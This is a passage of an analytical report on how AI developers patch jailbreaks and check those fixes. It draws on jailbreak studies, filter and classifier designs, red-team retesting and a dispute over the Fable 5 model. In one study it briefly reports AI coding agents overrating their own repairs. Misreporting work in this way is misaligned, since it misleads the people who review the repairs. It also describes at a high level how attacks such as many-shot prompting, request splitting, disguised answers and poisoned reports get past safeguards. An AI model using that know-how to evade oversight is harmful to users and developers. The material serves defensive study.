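*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) later reported a more hopeful result. Fine-tuning a model on examples of the attack that ended in suitable refusals flattened the slope substantially, reducing α as well as changing C. A lower α makes a much bigger difference. In the same illustration, halving α from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the number of examples from 64 to 8^4, or 4,096.

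The two findings conflict, so a developer can't assume either outcome for a new model. The developer can check with fairly little effort by running the attack at several lengths before and after the patch and comparing the slopes. A retest at only the reported length can't show whether the patch raised C or lowered α.

In the 2024 research, changing the prompt before the model read it worked better than fine-tuning. In one case, it cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%, according to Schaeffer. The 2025 researchers also combined fine-tuning with cleaning the input. Methods like these depend on detecting the attack in the text, so they may share the weaknesses of filters.

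A patch can also make an attack take more tries without stopping it. Luo and Han used the classifier Llama Guard 3 to check Vicuna's answers, then ran SequentialBreak, which hides a harmful request among other questions or in a game. A single pass through the attack's three templates succeeded on 52% of requests without the filter and 35% with it. After twelve passes, success rose to 100% without the filter and 97% with it. But the same filter cut the success of refusal suppression over five tries from 94% to 4%.

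A patch that forces an attacker to make more attempts still helps, because it deters casual users and gives the developer more chances to notice the attack. Luo and Han mention that Anthropic may apply stronger filters to accounts with repeated violations, which would make an attack that needs thirty attempts much less useful than one that needs two. Without limits like this, a patient attacker or a simple script can often make the extra attempts.

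### What software patches show

Software developers have dealt with incomplete repairs for much longer than AI developers have. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use, and an exploit is an input or code that uses it. The person who reports a flaw often supplies a proof of concept, which is a sample exploit that triggers it. Rerunning the sample after the repair is like replaying a reported jailbreak after a patch.

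Researchers at Northwestern University measured how much such a replay can miss. They asked AI coding agents to repair 112 real security bugs from 84 open-source projects, as Pogorelec (2026) describes in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*. They checked each patch against the proof of concept, then against the tests that the project's maintainers had written for the official repair. Patches from the newest model they tried, Claude Opus 4.7, stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the maintainers' tests only about 61% of the time. About a third of its patches that looked successful on replay therefore failed the maintainers' tests.

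Not all of those patches left the flaw in place. In one example from PHP, a programming language, the official repair corrects the faulty logic, while another patch returns an error whenever the inputs look unusual. The second patch stops the crash but also breaks calls that PHP should handle. A patched language model can likewise refuse harmless requests (over-blocking), and replaying the attack can't reveal this.

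The researchers call a patch "strictly worse than no fix at all" if it blocks the route to the crash but leaves the flaw, because it gives false assurance. That seems too strong for a jailbreak that is already circulating, since even a narrow patch stops people who only copy the published prompt. But it is a fair warning that the developer will then mark the problem as solved and stop looking.

*How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) is a study by 1Password, which sells security products. Its researchers asked two AI models to repair six recent vulnerabilities and analysed 6,080 patches. They classed 26.0% as clean repairs. Another 20.1% removed the vulnerability but wrongly changed how the program behaved, and the remaining 53.9% left the vulnerability in place, added a new one, or both. More than a third of the patches that removed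 the vulnerability were fragile, because they blocked the path to the dangerous operation but left the operation available.

These percentages need caution. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, the paper by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet that reported them, used flaws whose official repairs were complicated, so the figures don't describe ordinary bugs. The two models also graded the patches. A hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, cites the paper as saying that the automated grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. Some prompts deliberately gave the models wrong information about the cause or the repair. The share of clean repairs rose to 31% with carefully checked guidance and fell to 15% with incorrect guidance.

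The security firm Trail of Bits critically reviewed the study and found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches, or 86%, blocked the supplied exploit, according to Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*. 1Password judged that only 46% of patches removed the vulnerability without adding another. The 40-point gap is only a rough estimate, because the two figures cover different sets of patches and the grades are unreliable. But the reviewers accept that blocking an exploit is not a full repair. Wheeler also cites PatchBench, a benchmark of flaws in C and C++ that checks for a real repair, where the best agent solved 59% of the tasks.

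Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, let AI agents attack repaired software in five environments whose flaws had no published solutions. In each round that counted, a defending agent changed the code and an attacking agent, which could read the change, tried to break it. The attacker won 115 of 117 rounds.

This result is less dramatic than it looks, because an "attacker win" includes repairs that simply broke the program. The defender won only if the repaired program could be built, still worked and resisted attack. The rounds also continued earlier sessions, and the researchers examined only five of them in detail. In one of those, they confirmed that the repair had stopped the original exploit and that the attacker then read the repair and got round it. The study shows that this happens, but the figure of 115 out of 117 doesn't measure how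 often.

Heldt and colleagues also looked at 524 intervals in which the original exploit had stopped working, the software did not change, and they had run at least one other exploit. Another exploit succeeded in 92 of them, or 17.6%. Replaying only the original exploit would have indicated a successful fix in all 524 intervals, including these 92. Some intervals captured half-finished work, and many came from the same sessions, so this is not a general failure rate either. The true number of failures may be higher, since the researchers could count only the exploits they tried.

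The agents also often overrated their own repairs. They described 12 of the scored repairs to unpublished flaws as complete, but 9 of those earned less than full marks. In one pair of attempts, both agents stopped the original exploit, but only the agent given a hint about the flaw's location in the code passed the additional security tests.

### Where the comparison with software fails

That hint could help because the flaw was in a particular place. Software vulnerabilities often have a root cause that a programmer can find and change. In Spring AI, one of 1Password's six cases, user input could reach a component that evaluates expressions unsafely. Many of the AI-written patches neutralised certain characters in the input, which could block the sample exploit but leave others possible. The correct repair replaces the component with a restricted version. What the attacker sends then matters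 much less, and a reviewer can read the code to see why.

A trained model may have no equivalent component. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that training has adjusted together, and developers usually can't find a small group that causes a jailbreak and does nothing else. The weakness may also be inseparable from a useful ability. Many-shot jailbreaking and bijection learning both rely on the model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt, and Schaeffer notes that learning from harmless examples often follows the same kind of power law as many-shot jailbreaking. A developer who removed that ability would stop both attacks but ruin the model for many ordinary tasks.

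Most jailbreak patches therefore resemble the fragile repair in Spring AI. They recognise or refuse certain inputs but leave the ability that the attack uses in place. Such a patch would suggest poor work in software engineering, but model developers often have no other option.

The product around the model is an exception, because much of it is ordinary software. If a jailbreak works because a filter never receives the text of attached files, developers can identify the code responsible, and one change can close that route for every prompt. They should look for such a cause before collecting examples for training. They can also remove a tool or restrict who may use it, which limits the harm from undiscovered variants.

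A trained detector can catch kinds of jailbreak that were absent from its training examples, as Hawkins and colleagues found, whereas fixing one faulty path in a program usually does nothing for a second path with the same mistake. The failure rates from software are therefore poor estimates of the share of jailbreak variants that will still work after a patch, which could be higher or lower.

Software researchers also have a better standard for judging a repair. The Northwestern team could measure the gap between 90% and 61% because maintainers had already fixed each bug and written tests for the correct behaviour. A jailbreak has no official fix to compare against, so the developer has to decide which other attacks the patch should stop and which harmless requests it should still allow, then write the tests.

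## Choosing how much of the family to repair

A developer who has one reported jailbreak can block its text, block generated variants of it, block the harmful answer however the attacker obtains it, or remove the capability or access that makes the answer possible. Broader repairs stop more attacks, but they usually take longer to build or block more harmless requests. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic says it considers whether the jailbreak is public, how universal it is, how much of the model's ability it preserves, and each response's cost and effect on legitimate users. Adjusting existing classifiers often takes Anthropic one to ten days, while a new kind of defence takes weeks to months. A developer can therefore release a narrow repair first and replace it with a broader one later, as long as the case stays open until then.

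### Blocking the reported text

Exact matching against a list of known attack prompts takes almost no compute and hardly ever blocks a harmless request, but changing one word defeats it. A looser match can catch light rewording. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) tested a defence with one layer that compares each prompt with a store of known jailbreaks. GPT-4o-mini replaced words with synonyms in 1,440 known jailbreak prompts, stopping when a prompt's similarity score fell below the threshold for a match or after 20 rounds. Only 232 prompts (16.1%) got past the store, and the remaining layers cut successful jailbreaks to 20 (1.4%).

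The unaltered prompts succeeded more often, 4.9% of the time, and the developers suggest that rewording weakened the attacks. Swapping in synonyms also doesn't change an attack's structure. The result supports using similarity matching against people who lightly edit a published prompt, but switching to a different template or code changes much more of the text.

### Blocking generated variants

A developer can also have a language model write many attacks similar to the reported one and build the repair from the whole collection. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) called generating these similar attacks jailbreak proliferation. They tested how much such a repair can block when the developer has seen only one example of each attack strategy.

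The attacks used six strategies. Three were PAIR, many-shot jailbreaking and ReNeLLM. The other three were Skeleton Key, which asks the model to add a warning instead of refusing; Crescendo, which leads up to the request over several turns; and writing the request in a cipher. The targets were GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each behind the input filter Llama Guard 2.

For each strategy, Peng and colleagues gave another model one successful example and a different harmful request. They told it to summarise the strategy and then write a new prompt that applied it to the new request. They generated 1,000 such attempts per strategy and used them, together with harmless prompts, in five kinds of repair:

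- Regular expressions are text patterns. A language model wrote them and revised them until they matched the attacks and spared a set of harmless prompts.
- Fine-tuning trained the input filter further on the attacks and the harmless prompts.
- The embedding method turned each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then trained a simple classifier on those lists.
- The few-shot method showed the input filter the five most similar known attacks each time it judged a prompt.
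- The defence prompt was a short text, added after the user's prompt, that reminded the model of its principles.

They then tested each repair on new prompts from the same strategies and on an unseen variant of each strategy. For instance, the many-shot variant used more examples, and the cipher variant used a different code. The training set and the two test sets shared no harmful requests.

Fine-tuning the input filter worked best. Averaged over the three models, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the same strategies and by 93.6% on the unseen variants. Regular expressions also cut the rate by more than 93% on the same strategies, but they lost much more of their effect on the unseen variants. A developer who tested only the same strategies would have rated both methods highly.

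When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the filter on the original examples alone, the average ASR across both test sets was 12%. With 1,000 generated attack attempts per strategy, it was about 1.3%. They repeated the originals to keep the amount of training data equal, so the gain came from variety, not longer training. Using a more capable generator helped less. Going from the weakest to the strongest cut the fine-tuned filter's ASR by about 40%, but some of the better generators in between did worse than weaker ones.

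However, the generator was instructed to keep the example's strategy and structure and to change the harmful request. The 1,000 generated prompts therefore differ more in topic than in settings, so the result on unseen variants depends heavily on how well the filter generalises. Some attempts also failed. In one, the generator encoded a muddled question about secure access instead of a request to break into a network. Attacks that need exact encoding, such as bijection learning, may be especially hard to generate this way.

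Peng and colleagues also chose the unseen variants in advance, and nobody searched for prompts that a repaired filter still let through. The 15-fold reduction therefore applies to attackers who happen to use another version of the attack, and it could be much smaller for attackers who respond to the patch. The repair also can't begin until someone notices a successful attack, and they accept that this may be inadequate where a single harmful answer can cause great damage.

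Attackers can also sabotage the repair process by submitting tainted reports. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that these reports can make the retrained filter block harmless requests or miss real attacks.

### Harmless requests that resemble the attack

Fine-tuning the filter in *Rapid Response* barely increased the number of harmless requests it refused. Peng and colleagues measured this on WildChat, a collection of ordinary ChatGPT conversations from which its creators had removed inappropriate content. They had also trained the filter on WildChat prompts, which they note probably helped it. The bigger problem is that ordinary conversations rarely resemble an attack, so they can't show whether a repair blocks harmless requests that do.

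Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested those requests directly in *PatchBench*. For each open model, they collected 50 jailbreak prompts that had drawn usable harmful answers from that model. They then generated 19 harmful variants of each prompt (paraphrases, translations, and changes of spelling, punctuation or capitals) and 10 harmless neighbours. Five neighbours kept the structure of the original prompt, and the other five reused its alarming words in an innocent context.

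They then applied four activation steering methods, which change a model's internal states while it runs, to push it towards refusing. The table gives the results for two of the models. The harmful prompts include the original.

| Repair | Llama 8B: harmful prompts refused | Llama 8B: harmless neighbours answered | Gemma 4B: harmful prompts refused | Gemma 4B: harmless neighbours answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
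| None | 31.2% | 97.1% | 18.2% | 98.8% |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | 65.8% | 94.8% |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
| AST | 88.4% | 47.8% | 87.1% | 28.4% |
| CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | 58.5% | 76.8% |

AST pushes every prompt towards refusal, while the other methods try to spare harmless ones. On Gemma, AST and AdaSteer stopped about the same share of harmful prompts, but the model answered only 28.4% of the harmless neighbours with AST, compared with 86.7% with AdaSteer. A wide repair therefore doesn't have to cause as much over-blocking as AST did. On Llama, though, every method made the model refuse more than a quarter of the harmless neighbours.

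A general benchmark can miss this damage. CAST lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by 0.07 points, while the share of harmless neighbours it answered fell by 26.3 points. Canesse and colleagues chose neighbours close to the attack, so these figures greatly overstate the effect on an average user. They are more relevant to people whose work involves the same vocabulary, such as chemists and security staff. The harmful variants were also close to the original attack, so a high score doesn't show that a repair would work against other settings of an attack method.

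### Blocking the harmful outcome

Someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs the same information whichever template or code they use to ask for it. A developer can therefore use an outcome filter, which tries to recognise the dangerous content regardless of the method. A repair built from variants aims to block particular attack configurations for every request. An outcome filter instead aims to block a dangerous request in every configuration, so if it works, it also covers attack families that nobody has reported.

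Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented example. Anthropic trains them on artificial conversations generated from a "constitution", a set of rules about what the model may and may not help with. The first generation used one classifier for the input and another for the output. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this pair cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it required 23.7% more computation and raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

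*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports two weaknesses in that design. Attackers could split a request into innocent-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless when read without the question. The Anthropic researchers replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the input while the model is still writing. This raised the compute needed to run the classifiers by about 50%, so they put a classifier that uses less compute in front to decide which exchanges needed closer checking.

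In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, which turns the model's own activations into a score:

z_probe = W · ψ + b

Here ψ is the list of activations at the current point in the text, and W and b are numbers learned in training. A higher score means that the exchange looks more harmful. The probe costs almost nothing because the model has already computed the activations. When the score passes a threshold, as it did for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

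z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

The probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes, which helps explain why Cunningham and colleagues got better results from combining them than from using either alone.

To test each version, they paid outside red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) to look for jailbreaks that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

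| Version | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final version during an estimated 1,736 hours of this testing, or 0.005 per thousand attempts. That is the lowest rate of the four, but it depends on a single discovery. If the final version were as weak as the last generation, red-teamers would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and they would still have about a 12% chance of finding one or none. If it were only as strong as the two-stage cascade, that chance would be about 48%. These calculations treat attempts as independent,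 which they are not, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the protected model, some of the questions and the rewards between rounds of testing. The results are moderate evidence that the final version is stronger than the last generation and almost no evidence that it is stronger than the cascade. The reduction in computation is much better established.

The false positive rate is also low. In a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the final version flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of those were presumably real attacks, so the rate for harmless queries should be no higher than that. Anthropic describes the 0.05% rate as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%, but the drop is only about 32% from the 0.073% that the researchers' own rebuilt version of the previous generation refused. An average over all traffic can also hide over-blocking in a few fields. The probe flagged harmless scientific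 requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

None of the paid red-teamers found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside that programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) describes an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers and recommends that developers also monitor for attacks across many interactions.

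Getting past an outcome filter can make the model's answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 with hard multiple-choice science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other, while guessing would give about 25%. But *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) examined 28 jailbreaks and reached the conclusion in its title. Most of those jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers attacking deployed safeguards, so a developer shouldn't rely on jailbroken answers being poor.

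An outcome filter also covers only the outcomes its developer has defined. Anthropic designs its classifiers to block a narrow class of weapons-related content, not single facts that are commonly available. A jailbreak that fails to get weapons content past these classifiers might still get help with fraud or hacking. Covering those subjects would require more rules and training examples, and the filter could mistakenly block harmless requests about each one.

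Developers can also change the model's own behavior without training on a particular attack. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) places a small learned prefix before every input to make a model behave more like a safer reference model. For LLaMA-2, the prefix increases the parameter count by 0.003%, so a developer could easily distribute it between major releases. The method needs a safer model to imitate, and the repaired model will probably share many of that model's weaknesses.

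### Removing the capability or the access

If a model can't produce an answer, no variant of any attack can extract it. A developer can remove a tool, leave dangerous material out of training, or restrict a capability to certain users. But harmless users then lose the capability too, and some abilities that jailbreaks exploit, such as learning from examples in the prompt, are too useful to remove.

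Restricting access lets some users keep a capability that others lose. Anthropic exempts some customers from its weapons classifiers if their work requires it, after manually checking that each organisation is legitimate, follows Anthropic's policies and has good information security. The checks take staff time, and legitimate users without an institution behind them may struggle to pass.

An attacker could still misuse an exemption, steal an exempt customer's access key or steal the model itself. These risks have little to do with how a prompt is written. Anthropic considers these routes unlikely and pays outside firms to look for leaked keys. A developer who chooses this kind of repair should test account security and the vetting process, because replaying the jailbreak from an ordinary account would test neither.

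### How scope affects the time to finish

Narrow repairs may be quick to make individually, but a developer needs many of them. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, calculate how long it takes to close every attack through repeated rounds of testing and repair. They make three assumptions:

- Discovery: in every round, each attack that still works has at least some fixed chance of being found.
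- Effective repair: once testers find an attack, the next version of the system blocks it.
- Retention: later updates never reopen an attack that the developer has already closed.

Suppose there are N attacks, and testers try one at random in each round. When k attacks still work, the chance of picking one of them is k/N, so the average wait for the next discovery is N/k rounds. If each repair closes only the attack that testers found, k falls from N to 1 one step at a time, and the expected total is:

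N/N + N/(N − 1) + … + N/1 = N × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) = N·H_N

H_N is the sum in brackets, known as the Nth harmonic number. For 1,000 attacks it is about 7.485, so the developer needs about 7,485 rounds. Progress is fast at first and then very slow. The first 500 attacks take about 693 rounds, and the last ten take about 2,929.

A patch region is a set of attacks that a single repair closes. If the 1,000 attacks form 10 regions of 100, finding any attack in a region lets the developer close the whole region. The same reasoning then applies to regions instead of attacks, so the expected total for m regions is m·H_m rounds. For 10 regions, this is 10 × 2.929, or about 29 rounds. The developer also makes 10 repairs instead of 1,000. If each repair took one to ten days and they were made one at a time, the repairs alone would take 10 to 100 days instead of roughly 3 to 27 years.

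Regions depend on the repair as well as on the attacks. A filter that recognises encoded text in general might put every bijection code into one region, while a filter that lists known codes puts each code in its own. The regions are given in the model, but a real developer has to test how far a repair extends.

Repairs can also fail. If each attempt has a 50% chance of clearing a region and a failed attempt changes nothing, the expected number of rounds doubles to about 59. For systems whose answers vary, Majumdar and Chavan allow an attack to count as blocked if its chance of success is below a chosen threshold. Whether a repair like the fine-tuned filter in *Rapid Response* clears a region therefore depends partly on how high a success rate the developer tolerates.

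#### Regions that testers rarely find

Real testers don't find all regions equally easily. Let ηᵢ be the minimum chance of finding a working attack from region i in any round while the region is still open. The chance that the region stays open for t rounds is then at most (1 − ηᵢ)^t. Adding these chances gives an upper limit on the probability that any region is still open, and summing that limit over all rounds gives a limit on the expected time T:

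P(T > t) ≤ Σ (1 − ηᵢ)^t

E[T] ≤ Σ 1/ηᵢ

For ten equal regions, each ηᵢ is 0.1. The upper limit on the expected time is 100 rounds, much higher than the exact figure of 29. A developer who wants more certainty than an average gives can use the first formula. By that formula, the chance that any region is still open after 51 rounds is below 5%.

Now suppose nine regions contain 111 attacks each and the tenth contains one. There are still 1,000 attacks and ten regions, but testers find the last region with probability 0.001 per round. Finding that region alone takes 1,000 rounds on average, and the formula limits the total to 1,081. One rare attack makes the job about 34 times as long, and testers need almost 3,000 rounds to be 95% sure of finding it. A large region can cause the same delay if the testers' methods seldom reach it.

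Wider patches for the other nine regions would barely shorten this wait, but a different search method could shorten it much more. Suppose the developer gives one round in five to a human team that has a 5% chance per round of finding the rare region. The average chance per round becomes 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0108, and the expected wait for that region falls from 1,000 rounds to about 93. Majumdar and Chavan also count reports of real incidents as a way of finding attacks, but the harm may already have happened by the time a report arrives.

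Retention may be the hardest assumption to meet, because further training can weaken earlier safety training. In the example of ten equal regions, an open region has a 10% chance of being closed each round. If a closed region also had a 1% chance of reopening each round, each region would be open about 9% of the time in the long run (0.01 / (0.01 + 0.1) = 0.091). On average, almost one of the ten would be open at any moment, however long the developer continued.

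#### When the number of attacks has no limit

The calculations so far assume a fixed number of attacks. If developers keep allowing longer inputs or adding tools, new attacks become possible. Majumdar and Chavan show that a developer can then eventually block each attack even though at least one is always unblocked.

In Majumdar and Chavan's example, the attacks form an endless list, and the defence permanently blocks the first t of them by round t. At round 500, attack number 500 stops working, but attack number 501 and all those after it still work. Every attack is eventually blocked, but there is no round by which all of them are. An attacker can use any that still work, although they also model when searching for one would not be worth the attacker's effort.

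If a developer caps the input length and keeps the set of tools unchanged, the number of possible text attacks becomes finite again, so under the three assumptions the developer can eventually finish patching them. There can still be far too many to patch one by one, as there are with the letter codes used in bijection learning.

The endless-list argument also assumes that a defence blocks only a finite number of attacks at any one time. Outcome filters and access restrictions can block an unlimited number of prompts at once, so the argument doesn't rule out their providing complete coverage. But people have already found universal jailbreaks for Constitutional Classifiers, which is practical evidence against complete coverage by outcome filters.

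## How fixes are usually validated

In their 2026 publications, OpenAI and Anthropic describe four ways to check a fix: replaying the attack, running a fixed set of tests, counting the harmless requests that the safeguards block, and letting outsiders attack again.

### Replaying the reported attack

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 has one of the fullest published accounts of a replay. The company spent over 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. It then tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model tries to reproduce known flaws in open-source software. The table gives the results for Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model.

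| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, with blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, with the original safeguards | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, after further mitigations | 0% |

With blocking switched off, the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability, so the safeguards must have caused nearly all of the drop from 83.0%. OpenAI also counted completed tasks, which is less error-prone than having an automatic judge grade text.

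Validating a fix requires knowing how often the attack succeeded before the fix. An attack that succeeds on 10% of independent tries has a 12% chance of failing 20 times in a row even without a patch. If a developer reports only 20 failures after a patch, those failures could be due to luck.

However, OpenAI used this jailbreak to decide what to strengthen, and it claims the 0% result only for "this attack".

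A replay can also fail because the old prompt no longer fits the new system, even though the method behind it still works. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports that Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, found a way to make a model exploit a flaw in Firefox despite an early version of the safeguards. The firm needed five days to adapt the method to the launch version of the safeguards, which it tested on another model, Opus 4.8. Replaying the old attack unchanged would presumably have made it look fixed.

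### Running a fixed benchmark

A fixed benchmark is a set of requests and attacks that testers run against every version of a system. Testers can use it to find out whether a fix for one attack has reopened another, which they can't learn by replaying only the latest reported attack. They can also use it to compare versions fairly. For *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence ran four families of automated attack against Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using 7,826 harmful requests. The same five judge models rechecked every apparent success, and at least four had to agree, so differences between the three models are unlikely to come from a change of judge. Because the panel saw only apparent successes, it could remove false alarms but couldn't find harmful answers that the first check had missed.

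A fixed benchmark is much weaker evidence about attacks it doesn't contain than about those it does. An outside partner, which Anthropic doesn't name, sent harmful cyber requests to Fable 5 with its launch safeguards, on their own and inside 30 public jailbreaks. Fable 5 complied with none of them. The UK AI Security Institute tested the same safeguards and within a few hours developed a jailbreak that drew answers to single requests about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Developers can train against public jailbreaks, but the institute's testers could write new ones. A patched system that fails on a public set clearly needs more work, but a perfect score is weak evidence that it will resist unpublished variants.

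Benchmarks also become too easy. OpenAI introduced harder tests of disallowed content because newer models were scoring near the maximum on the standard ones. It also built a difficult test for GPT-5.6's monitors from borderline user requests, conversations that its investigators wanted the monitors to catch, and artificial examples. The monitors caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology examples and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. The model may still refuse requests that the monitors miss, so these figures don't give the share of harmful requests that succeed. But they show that a system can reduce one strong jailbreak's success rate to 0% while its monitors miss about a fifth of a broader set of cybersecurity examples.

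### Counting blocked harmless requests

A catch rate should be reported with a false positive rate, because a monitor that blocked everything would catch 100% of harmful requests. OpenAI doesn't give a false positive rate with its monitor results. It says that Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models and that they can inconvenience harmless users, but it doesn't say how often this happens.

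For the model's own refusals in biology, OpenAI reports results for both harmless and severe requests. Sol answered 98.9% of harmless requests, compared with 91.7% for GPT-5.5, but its rate of safe responses to the most severe requests was 94.3%, down from 95.8%. With both results, readers can judge whether the gain in usefulness on these tests justifies the slight loss in safety.

The choice of harmless requests can greatly change the measured refusal rate. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 with its classifiers on, the model refused 0.01% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects through the API and 0.49% on the company's website. But three days after the launch, Anthropic acknowledged that many users had complained that the safeguards were too broad.

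These facts are compatible. The test used single prompts from 16 policy areas, so it is weak evidence about long coding sessions. It also counted refusals, so it may have missed blocked requests that the less capable Opus 4.8 then answered. After a patch to a coding safeguard, the similar but harmless requests to test are ordinary code review and debugging.

### Letting outsiders attack again

A replay test ends when the prompt fails, but a person who knows the method can change the prompt and try again. The UK institute's testers did this with GPT-5.6. They reported jailbreaks, OpenAI improved the system, and they attacked it again. They could see the exact policy wording, the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts, which a real attacker would not see.

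According to OpenAI, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of testing up to the launch, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks it received, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

This is the strongest public sign that a leading developer's fixes may leave related attacks working. But OpenAI doesn't say how closely each round's jailbreaks resembled those it had just fixed. The fixes were too narrow if the new jailbreaks were variants of the old ones, but they may have been good if the new jailbreaks used unrelated methods that exploited other weaknesses in the system.

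Four private organisations also tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month. OpenAI says it mitigated all their findings before launch, but it doesn't give success rates for the individual fixes or say whether the organisations confirmed them.

Outside testers also need access to the version the public will use. The Decoder, a news site, reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the earlier GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify the final version because of a configuration problem in the deployed system.

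The number of attempts is a poor measure of how thorough such a test was. By 5 June 2026, participants in a public bug bounty, which pays people for finding weaknesses, had made about 100,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. They found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on individual tasks. A private competition on Fable 5 had 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. Anthropic cautions that participants couldn't automate much of their work because they had no access to the programming interface, and couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked.

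The UK institute's success within hours is consistent with these results, because getting a model to answer single requests is easier than getting it to complete the full tasks that the competitions required. After about two more days, the institute could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably to the end. Its testing was still under way when Anthropic released the model.

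Outsiders can also discover that a weak reported attack belongs to a dangerous family. Anthropic says government testers built an automated system that improved a less effective jailbreak until it became universal.

Anthropic now invites researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. In its announcement, Anthropic promises to review submissions but doesn't say whether reporters will get to test the fix.

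### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of vetted partners for defensive security work. The public got Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either form, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone.

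The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and adds that the government had supplied only verbal evidence.

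*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, is less favourable to Anthropic. It says the government acted after the company did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter raised a wider fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models.

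Anthropic argued that the finding didn't justify a recall. In its tests, several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no capability unique to Mythos-class models.

Anthropic also said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of work, and that perfect resistance was probably not yet possible for any developer. It kept customer data for 30 days to investigate attacks.

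At least one outside expert agreed about the Amazon findings. Katie Moussouris, the head of the security firm Luta Security, had read them and described the technique as prompting for defensive work (quoted in Ma, 2026, *'It's not a jailbreak'*).

The comparison with other models is a good argument that the technique did little harm, although Anthropic ran the tests itself. It doesn't show that the safeguards worked. Anthropic sets Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The company says the technique gave access to one of the low-risk behaviours the safeguards were supposed to block, so it was a jailbreak, though apparently a minor one.

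The claim about universal jailbreaks depends on how much a jailbreak must unlock to count. The UK institute's attack worked in more than one area of cybersecurity, but it couldn't reliably complete long tasks. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic also rejected a hacker's claim that he had jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch.

Anthropic trained a new classifier in response to the Amazon report. On 26 June, the government let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

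### What the 99% figure covers

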